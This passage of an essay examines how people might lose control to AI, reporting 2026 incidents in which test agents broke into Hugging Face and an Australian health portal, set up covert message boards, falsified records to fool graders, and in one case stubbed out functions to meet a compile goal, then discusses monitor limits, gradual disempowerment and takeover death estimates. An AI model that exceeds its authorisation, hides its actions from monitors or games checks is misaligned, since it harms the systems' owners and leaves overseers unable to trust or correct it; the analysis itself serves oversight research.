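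The AI would also have to gain influence over these records before it could use them to hide anything. Its first attempts would leave traces in records that were still accurate, so people could catch it at that stage if they were looking. Three cases from 2026 suggest that they might not be.

### Three breaches in 2026

In each of the three cases, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into real computer systems during a company's internal tests, but none of the cases was a takeover.

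| Breach | When it happened | When someone discovered it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19–20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July, source unknown; 21 July, source named |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |

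Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company itself detected an intrusion into its systems and announced on 16 July that an AI agent was responsible, but did not know whose it was. The company was in a similar position to the Tudor physicians, except that it knew it was under attack. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

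OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent that was supposed to work alone left a message for other agents in shared software. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

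On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board, and within days the agents had set up another. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. The company made the connection with Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July.

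The agents' intentions weren't well hidden either. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and one agent had written that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI had programs that scan this reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run them on these tests. It says its current programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

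The Medicare breach took much longer to emerge. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on government emails and text messages. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

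TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days, by American dates, from the breach to the email. OpenAI took the first 54 to discover what had happened. It attributed the other 30 to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government will investigate why it didn't discover the breach itself.

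OpenAI could still reconstruct much of what the agent had done. It told the government which kinds of files the agent had read and that the agent had left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Government staff then checked this account against their own logs.

Anthropic began looking for similar breaches on 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and by the next day had found three, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that its models had been told they had no internet access, but that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything before it contacted them. Anthropic could describe what each model had done and how the model's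 reasoning had changed as signs appeared that its targets were real.

### Too deep, or too much?

None of these delays seems to have occurred because the AIs' actions were beyond human understanding. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques, and that closer monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited previously unknown weaknesses, which fits Yudkowsky's warning about unforeseen options, but OpenAI's specialists could explain those weaknesses within weeks.

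Volume was a bigger problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and only six of them involved a breach. If it had read a random fraction $f$ of the runs, its chance of finding at least one of the six would have been about

$$1 - (1-f)^6$$

Reading a sample of 1,000 runs would have given Anthropic only a 4% chance of finding the problem. For a 95% chance, it would have had to read about 39% of the runs, or roughly 55,000. Spot checks are a poor way to find rare events, even when anyone who read an affected run would recognise the problem.

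The records of the Hugging Face attack were even less manageable. OpenAI let three outside researchers study them for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of words long. Even if the transcripts averaged only 750,000 words, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them.

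The researchers estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and the researchers had to work out the times of individual actions themselves.

Wijk and colleagues also had to let an AI do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They report that it made errors they didn't catch for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. As with an AI that approves another AI's work, they could rely on its account only as far as they had independent reasons to trust it.

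In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also deliberately falsified the record of something they did. The examples the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, though they might have missed subtler ones. The agents were mostly trying to fool a program they expected to mark their work. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

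The incident is therefore good evidence that AI agents can learn to tamper with the records people rely on, but much weaker evidence about how well people would detect an AI that was trying to hide from them.

Volume and inattention explain the delays, but this is only partly reassuring because an AI can produce as much output as its computing power allows. The AI in the persuasion study beat world-class debaters by writing more than they could, and OpenAI's agents acted faster than its staff could follow. A hostile AI might not need a method that humans can't understand if it could hide a few ordinary harmful acts among millions of harmless ones.

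Programs can search through far more than people can. OpenAI has since required monitoring in tests of its most capable models that use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But checking alarms also takes time. If a program wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, a billion runs would produce 100,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, checking them would take 25 people a year.

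### Estimating what nobody found

Anthropic found its three breaches because it looked for them, and companies that haven't looked may have had breaches they don't know about.

Researchers could estimate how many breaches a review had missed by having a second team search the same records independently. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. If the first team finds $a$ breaches, the second finds $b$, and $c$ of them are the same, the total is roughly

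$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}$$

For example, if one team found 12 breaches, the other found 10, and 8 of these were the same, the estimated total would be 15. The teams would have found 14 different breaches, so about one would remain undiscovered. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That review could provide the second count.

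The method assumes that no breach is especially hard to find. An AI that hid its acts skilfully might evade both teams, which would make the estimate too low. Companies could partly test for this by planting harmless fake breaches in their records and counting how many the reviewers found. If reviewers found only 60 out of 100, they would probably be missing real breaches of the same kind. Even if they found all 100, they could still miss kinds of breach that nobody had thought to plant.

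## Could people lose control by relying on work they cannot judge?

People could lose control this way even if no AI system hid anything. They might hand over one decision after another because AI chose better than they did, until they could no longer take back the power to decide. Everyone might know this was happening and agree to each step.

### How approval stops mattering

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI to plan its orders and prices, and a manager called Priya has to approve each plan. At first she studies every plan for a week. A rival chain approves its AI's plans the same day, and its costs fall by 2p for each pound of sales, so it lowers its prices by the same amount. If Priya's chain earns 3p on the pound, it would keep only 1p after matching those prices. Her directors ask her to work faster, and as the plans get more complicated she starts to approve ones she doesn't understand.

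Her approval tells the directors something only if she is more likely to approve a good plan than a bad one. If she approves good plans with probability $g$ and bad ones with probability $b$, her approval changes the odds that a plan is good as follows:

$$\text{odds after approval} = \frac{g}{b} \times \text{odds before}$$

Suppose one plan in ten is bad. When Priya had a week, she approved 95% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, so about 2% of the plans she approved were bad. If she now approves 98% of both, one approved plan in ten is bad, the same as if nobody had reviewed them. Her few refusals are random and cost the chain money, so the directors have a good reason to end them. The chain may still earn more than it did when people drew up the plans, because people made bad plans too.

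By this point Priya has no real influence over the plans, but the chain still has control because its directors could drop the AI and hire people instead. They would lose that option if the experienced buyers had retired, suppliers dealt only with other AIs, and a month of human planning would bankrupt the chain. People have lost control when they cannot refuse or undo the AI's decisions, even if they all want to.

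One supermarket chain in this position would not amount to a takeover, but banks, armies and ministries could end up in the same position. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate between AIs, imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people would have no other options, and the AI system could stop them from reversing the change, because AIs that didn't want it reversed would be doing almost everything in the world.

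This would disempower people whether or not it counted as an AI takeover, which is debatable because they would have consented to every step but perhaps never to the result.

### Getting what people can measure

Christiano described a similar path in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano thought machine learning would widen this gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals by searching through huge numbers of strategies.

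People would then give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they want. A police force might aim to reduce complaints. At first it might do this by preventing crime, but eventually it would suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, and their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

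Christiano expected people to correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures and restricting the worst practices. But the corrections would become too complicated for people to work out, so people would need AI to do that too, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. He doubted there would be a single moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and the changes would look like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that tried to stop would fall behind economically and militarily.

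Christiano's story is more plausible for decisions whose results people cannot observe directly. One could object that institutions have always chased measurable goals and that people have usually caught up with the abuses. That objection is fair when people can also see the results for themselves. A woman who comes home to a broken window knows she has been burgled, whatever the police statistics show. Nobody can see in the same way whether a policy will leave the country better off in fifty years.

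The second part of the post is mainly about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, but it ends with leaders who still have formal authority but discover they have no control. For example, military commanders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They might panic and order a strong response, but that order would have to pass through the same systems.

### Societies that stop needing people

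*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if every AI did what its user asked. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but the paper argues that a more important reason is that these systems can't function without people. Workers receive about 60% of US economic output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages, and therefore much of their influence as customers.

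A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. Governments with large oil revenues have less reason to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI profits. Human soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its own people, but automated forces might remove that limit.

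Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after it had harmed most of the people who believed it.

Elections might continue throughout, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Oversight boards might keep meeting but rely on other AIs to explain what they were overseeing. People could still live comfortably, perhaps better than they do now, although Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse version in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

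Companies would face Priya's problem on a larger scale. They would have little choice but to rely on AI work they couldn't judge, because those that kept strict human oversight would lose to those that didn't.

A healthy state might try to repair a damaged economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. The payments would replace lost wages but not the bargaining power that came from being useful.

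### Could advisers, owners or voters keep control?

People might protect their interests by using their own AI advisers. If Priya had an adviser that understood the plans and shared her aims, it could tell her which ones to refuse. She would need good evidence that the adviser was honest and competent, as would anyone who asks one AI to approve another's work.

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AIs is not enough, because society can drift away from human interests even while each AI follows its instructions. An honest AI adviser might tell each of ten supermarket chains that they would all be safer if they all kept some human planners, but that any chain that did so alone would go bankrupt. The advisers could then help the chains negotiate a deal and catch anyone who cheated, or help voters demand a law that applied to all of them. Countries would find this harder, because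 there is no world government to enforce such a law.

Owners and voters would also keep their legal powers. A pensioner who can't read a balance sheet still owns her shares, even though her fund manager knows far more about them. She keeps them because courts run by people will enforce her rights. If AI systems came to interpret and enforce the law, her rights would depend on those systems upholding them. Legal power is therefore most useful early, while the judges and officers who enforce it are still people.

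*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A long halt could give institutions time to adapt, but it would not help much if people already could not manage without the AI systems they had.

### More code than people can review

Software companies record who wrote and who reviewed each change, so researchers can measure how much the companies rely on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for productivity to double within a year. The officer would measure productivity by how many of each engineer's changes were merged, or added to the company's programs.

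The company reached the target in April 2026, ten months later. Active developers were then proposing an average of 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of changes had risen 3.1 times, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review. The company dealt with this mostly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | By the end of the study |
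|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI reviewed the change | 19% | 84% |

If the first column covers the same period as the early count of changes, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers may still have read some of those changes carefully.

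He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. They warn that such figures miss hidden defects and don't show whether the code will be easy to maintain. The company's chosen measure recorded the extra output but not the change in who was checking it. This is a small example of the problem Christiano described.

The evidence from open-source software is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors closed most AI-assisted changes without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with such signs. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests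 that a few very active contributors may have caused it.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to examine it before approving it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. This suggests that reviewers lack time more than interest.

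AI companies may rely on AI's work more than anyone else does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

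Outsiders can't easily check these figures. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* questioned an earlier claim of about 90%, and an Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune a range of 70% to 90% in January 2026. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show who decides what to build, and Anthropic says its staff still choose the goals.

An AI reviewer now reads proposed code changes at Anthropic before engineers merge them. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would have missed the rest. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes.

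### A million lines in eleven days

In an extreme case in May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude working at once to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. Bun, which Sumner created, is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. He describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). This is not an independent account, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

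The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the project took 11 days:

$$\frac{535{,}496}{11} \approx 48{,}700 \text{ lines a day}$$

If a person can carefully read 400 lines an hour, that is about 120 hours of reading a day. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, so the actual amount of reading was nearly twice as large. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to read them all.

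Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side, and relied on other checks for the rest. Two AI reviewers examined each piece of new code. They saw the code but not the reasoning of the AI that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real errors. When he noticed a recurring problem, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

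For example, Sumner asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, or turn into a form a computer can run. Claude replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which met the measurable goal but defeated its purpose. He noticed, and the problem stopped a few hours after he changed the instructions.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the AI systems finished the first translation in about two days. None of it worked yet, and most of the remaining time went on making it compile and pass Bun's existing tests. Those tests make more than a million checks and work with either version. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed all of them, and he confirmed that the tests were running.

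Anthropic has used the new version in its coding tool since June, and Willison (2026) found convincing evidence of this in his own copy of the tool. But the translation introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig always ran an instruction inside a certain check, but Rust removed the whole check, along with the instruction, from the version it built for users. The feature therefore worked for developers but broke for some users.

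### Testing work and being able to undo it

Tests let people reject bad work they have no time to read. Unlike Priya, Bun's tests didn't become less strict as the work increased. But they could catch only the kinds of failure that someone had thought to test for, and 19 others got through.

If people can also go back to the old version, they can recover from some of the failures that tests miss. Bun's users could stay on the last Zig version if the new one caused trouble. But going back gets harder as the team adds features only to the Rust version and engineers forget how the old code worked, so it helps only if the fault appears soon enough.

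Software is an easier case than policy or strategy because most of its faults appear quickly. Sumner also had an old program that showed what the new one should do, and he could run the same tests as often as he liked. A government that adopts an AI's pension reform has no earlier version to compare it with, and it can try the reform only once. In a war, the enemy would also react to an AI's strategy, and if the strategy failed, nobody could undo the losses.

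Policy is easier to judge than code in one respect, because people have more time to review it. A parliament might pass only a few dozen major laws a year, so it could spend months on each one, whereas Bun's AI systems wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute at their fastest. That extra time would disappear if governments let AI systems make thousands of smaller decisions or competed to pass laws faster.

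Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These figures would show how much people rely on AI, but not whether they could stop. To find that out, Priya's chain could run one region without the AI for a week each year and record how much money it lost. If the loss grew from £1 million to £20 million over five years, the directors would know that they were running out of time to stop relying on the AI.

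## Would people be killed or left alive without power?

AI systems that took over might kill people or leave them alive without power. Much would depend on whether the systems cared about people at all, whether they still had reason to fear them, and how many resources it would take to keep them alive.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

An AI with no feelings about people might still kill them because they could threaten it. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pointed out that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people alone could not. He thought that killing everyone would be easier than indefinitely watching people who were trying to evade surveillance.

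A commenter under the essay disagreed, arguing that an AI in full control could run several superintelligent guards for each person using little energy compared with what the person needs to live. If that is right, people would be in most danger from an AI that had not yet secured control.

An AI could also use people, and everything else alive, as fuel. All life on Earth contains very roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ joules of energy, and the Sun gives off $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ joules a second, so burning the whole living world would yield as much energy as the Sun produces in

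$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{3.8 \times 10^{26}} \approx 0.00005 \text{ seconds}$$

Soares argued that an indifferent AI would take the Sun's energy and also burn the Earth's forests if they yielded more energy than it spent collecting them, even though the forests seem too small a source to bother with. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze anyway.

People might also die as a side effect of the AI's projects. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Suppose AI systems built so many fusion-powered factories that these released another 120,000 terawatts of heat. The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the average temperature at the surface, now about 288 kelvin, would rise to roughly

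$$288 \times 2^{1/4} \approx 342 \text{ kelvin}$$

or 69°C, even before counting the extra water vapour, which would trap more heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, so energy use would have to double about 13 times. If it doubled every year, people would have 13 years.

Paul Christiano, replying to Soares under the essay, thought that ruining the climate through rapid industrial growth was a more plausible and much more important danger than enclosing the Sun.

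### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book argues that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity and would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

The second claim matters most here. It is based on how companies train AI. A chess program has no emotions, but it defends its pieces and exploits its opponent's mistakes because those habits win games. Lawfare quotes the book's general conclusion, that if a mind "is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want". Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), added that companies won't stop at an AI with modest wants. In his example, if OpenAI built an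 AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost any ambitious goal leaves no room for people. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. For example, an AI that wanted to prove theorems could prove more if it turned farmland into data centres.

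A common reply is that the solar system is so big that an AI could easily leave the Earth alone. The Earth, with radius $R$ and at distance $d$ from the Sun, intercepts only this fraction of the Sun's light:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

Yudkowsky compared this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he put at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, but Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford to. He would have to want whatever the money was for. Similarly, how little an AI would lose by sparing people would matter only if it wanted them to live.

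Perhaps people could trade with the AI for the sunlight they need. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work needed to supply each country with hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25 in Freedonia and from 50 hours to 45 in Sylvania. But Ricardo's law doesn't show that trade is better than theft. If Freedonia could save five hours by seizing Sylvania's land, a selfish Freedonia would seize it instead of trading.

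This is a strong argument that a superintelligence with huge ambitions and no concern for people would kill them. It doesn't show that an AI would have no concern for people. Soares told Christiano that his essay covered only the case of complete indifference, and that he wasn't claiming high confidence that people would get no future, even on a small scale.

### Would a little concern be enough?

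Christiano thought Soares should have estimated how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Leaving the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which is very little to an AI planning to use whole galaxies for billions of years.

An AI would therefore need to care only slightly about people to spare them. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano pointed out that societies spend far more than that on many things, including respect for gods that most people don't believe in. He suspected that most minds have messy preferences rather than a single simple goal, so he saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would have no concern for people.

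Someone who cares slightly about something won't always give up even a little for it. A commuter who slightly prefers trains with a buffet car will still take the faster train every day, but will choose the one with the buffet if the trains differ by only a second. If an AI valued people's survival at a millionth of everything it could have, and had to give up only a billionth to spare them, their survival would be worth a thousand times more to it than what it gave up.

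Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that the AI might care about people in the wrong way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally as people, and build a paradise for tiny worms because there are so many of them. Or it might keep people alive but edit them to suit its other tastes, much as a conservationist who loves nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

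These examples show that slight concern might not lead to a good future, but whether people would survive is a different question. In several of them, the AI does keep people alive, sometimes in terrible conditions. The editing case is harder to classify, because someone whose desires had been completely rewritten might no longer be the same person.

An AI might learn some concern for people from human writing, but that writing also contains cruelty. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* pointed out that human kindness ranges "from Buddha to Stalin", and that an AI trained to imitate people could fall anywhere in that range.

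People might also survive for a while because an AI would need them to repair power lines and drive lorries until it had enough robots. After that, their usefulness would no longer protect them. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced most of them. Most of the remaining horses were kept because people liked them.

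### How many people might die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who studied the records of the Hugging Face attack, guessed that if AI takes over, about 50% of the people alive at the time will die on average. He put the chance of human extinction in a takeover at about 25%, and called the subject very speculative.

His definitions affect these figures. He defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power while acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and outside any other human group's control. He excludes cases where AI systems gain that power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, which would include many of the people Yudkowsky and Soares imagine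 an AI editing. Extinction means that a takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

Greenblatt considered three causes of death:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill or drastically change people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

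He combined these into a 25% chance of extinction, and estimated that about 35% of people would die on average in the other cases:

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

So the 50% is an average over very different outcomes, and he was not predicting that half of humanity would die.

The figure for industrial growth depends mainly on whether AI would care at all. Greenblatt thought there was an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. For example, the AI might be too impatient to wait a month, or never get round to such a minor goal. That gives

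$$0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$$

or about a 70% chance that a small motive saves people from industrial growth. His reasons for the 85% include possible trade with aliens who might pay an AI to spare people. One reader who accepted the general argument put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. With 12.5% in place of 85%, the chance of rescue falls from about 70% to 10%. Most of the disagreement over industrial growth therefore comes from a single number that nobody knows how to measure.

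Christiano also put the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%, but he was more worried about fighting among AI systems. A month's delay might barely affect AI systems as a group but cause one of them to lose a war against the others. He considered such conflict the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. He thought weak AI systems might also kill many people because they had no other way to make sure of winning.

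In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin accepted some of Greenblatt's approach but expected either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argued that people would fight back desperately if an AI began to make the Earth uninhabitable, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. He compared a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, although the fatal ones often kill everyone on board.

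Levin gave a 29% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone or leave only a tiny fraction alive, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer. He concluded that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. One can reproduce that figure by assuming that half the population dies in the middle group:

$$\frac{29 + 8 \times 0.5}{29 + 8} \approx 0.89$$

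But this calculation leaves out the 63%, so it assumes that no takeover kills fewer than 1% of people. If some takeovers killed almost no one, the average would be lower. Levin's argument about resistance is also strongest if people see the danger while they can still fight. People who had already lost control of their armies might have to submit, and conquered peoples have often submitted even when they could have resisted.

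### What conquerors did with the people they conquered

After the Norman victory at Hastings in 1066, most of the surviving English leaders submitted to William the Conqueror within a few months. Twenty years later, English lords held only about a twentieth of the land. Some had died in rebellions and others had gone abroad, but many more had become tenants on estates their families used to own. William had brought his own followers to govern and fight, so he had little need for the English lords.

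Most of the peasants stayed where they were. They had new landlords but went on ploughing, because the Normans needed food and rent. But William spared them only while he felt secure. When the north of England rebelled, his army burned its crops and villages in the winter of 1069–70, and many thousands of people starved.

The Norman conquest shows that people can lose power without losing their lives, and that rulers kill more readily when they feel threatened. But it is a poor guide to whether people would survive an AI takeover, because the Normans needed the peasants' labor, while AI systems with enough robots could do both the lords' work and the peasants'. The Normans also needed breathable air and a mild climate, so any project of theirs that made England uninhabitable would have killed them too, which might not be true of AI systems.

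In much of the Americas, European settlers wanted the land more than the labour of the people living on it. Yudkowsky uses this example to show why trade might not protect people. The Americas are a closer comparison than Norman England, and a much grimmer one. Many Native Americans died from diseases the first Europeans unintentionally brought, so a side effect of conquest can kill more people than the fighting does. Another commenter on Soares's essay noted that the colonial powers constantly fought each other and still conquered everyone else, so competition between AI systems might not save people either.

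Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used history more systematically, estimating what advanced AI might do by 2070 from groups of comparable cases, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Different ways of combining the cases gave average chances of roughly 0.03% to 4% for human extinction and 16% to 26% for AI control over the resources people now have. On these figures, AI control is at least four times as likely as extinction.

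This is some evidence that people would be left alive without power rather than killed, but history is a biased source. Nobody belongs to a species that another species has wiped out, so people won't find such a case in their own past, however often it happens to other species.

### Four ways a takeover could go

Manheim suggested that if an AI's creations stayed within human understanding, people would be far more likely to end up disempowered than "eliminated in the blink of an eye". One way to test this is to check whether methods people can understand, and methods they can't, could each lead to either outcome. Here people can understand a method if they could follow a good explanation of it, even one that came too late.

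| | The AI kills people | The AI spares people |
|---|---|---|
| **People could understand its method** | AI systems release several engineered viruses at once. Virologists can explain how each one kills, but can't make vaccines in time. | Over ten years, AI-run companies buy the power grids and win contracts to run the armies. Newspapers report every deal. People keep their homes and pensions but no longer decide anything important. |
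| **People couldn't understand its method** | Machines that work on a principle no physicist can follow use up the oxygen in the air. | One morning every weapon fails, and nobody ever finds out why. AI systems now run the world, but farms and shops open as usual. |

Each of these stories is internally consistent. The method determines what the AI can do, but whether it kills people also depends on what it wants and fears. An AI that uses a method nobody can understand is therefore not necessarily more likely to kill people than one that uses an ordinary weapon.

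The first story doesn't require a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems with roughly human abilities could win by sheer numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run many copies. On the estimates he used, they could run several hundred million for a year, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, buy more computers and recruit human allies to rent property. Eventually they could build weapons or take over other people's.

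People already do all of these things. Karnofsky used "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his argument covers both columns of the table and doesn't predict which outcome is more likely.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, questions whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or find uses for them outside certain sectors. But it still finds a takeover plausible and does not treat such large numbers as critical to his conclusion.

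Manheim's claim was about likelihood, so it could still be true if most takeovers by understandable methods spared people. But Christiano and Greenblatt expect less powerful AI systems to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because it would be harder for those systems to win without killing. If AI systems stayed understandable because their abilities were limited, that would be a reason to expect more deaths.

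The phrase "in the blink of an eye" also refers to speed, which is separate from method and outcome. A nuclear war would kill people quickly by a method physicists have understood since the 1940s. People could also die out slowly by a method they couldn't understand, if births declined for two centuries and no doctor could find the cause. Manheim's contrast omits slow elimination. It also treats disempowerment as an alternative to elimination, though AI systems might disempower people first and eliminate them later. If people lost power in 2040 and their last descendants died of the effects in 2300, Greenblatt would count that as extinction.

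### A better version of Manheim's claim

If even the best AI methods stay within human understanding, an AI may be less likely to gain a sudden, decisive advantage. It might have to build factories, win allies and test weapons in ways experts would recognise, which would give people longer to resist or bargain.

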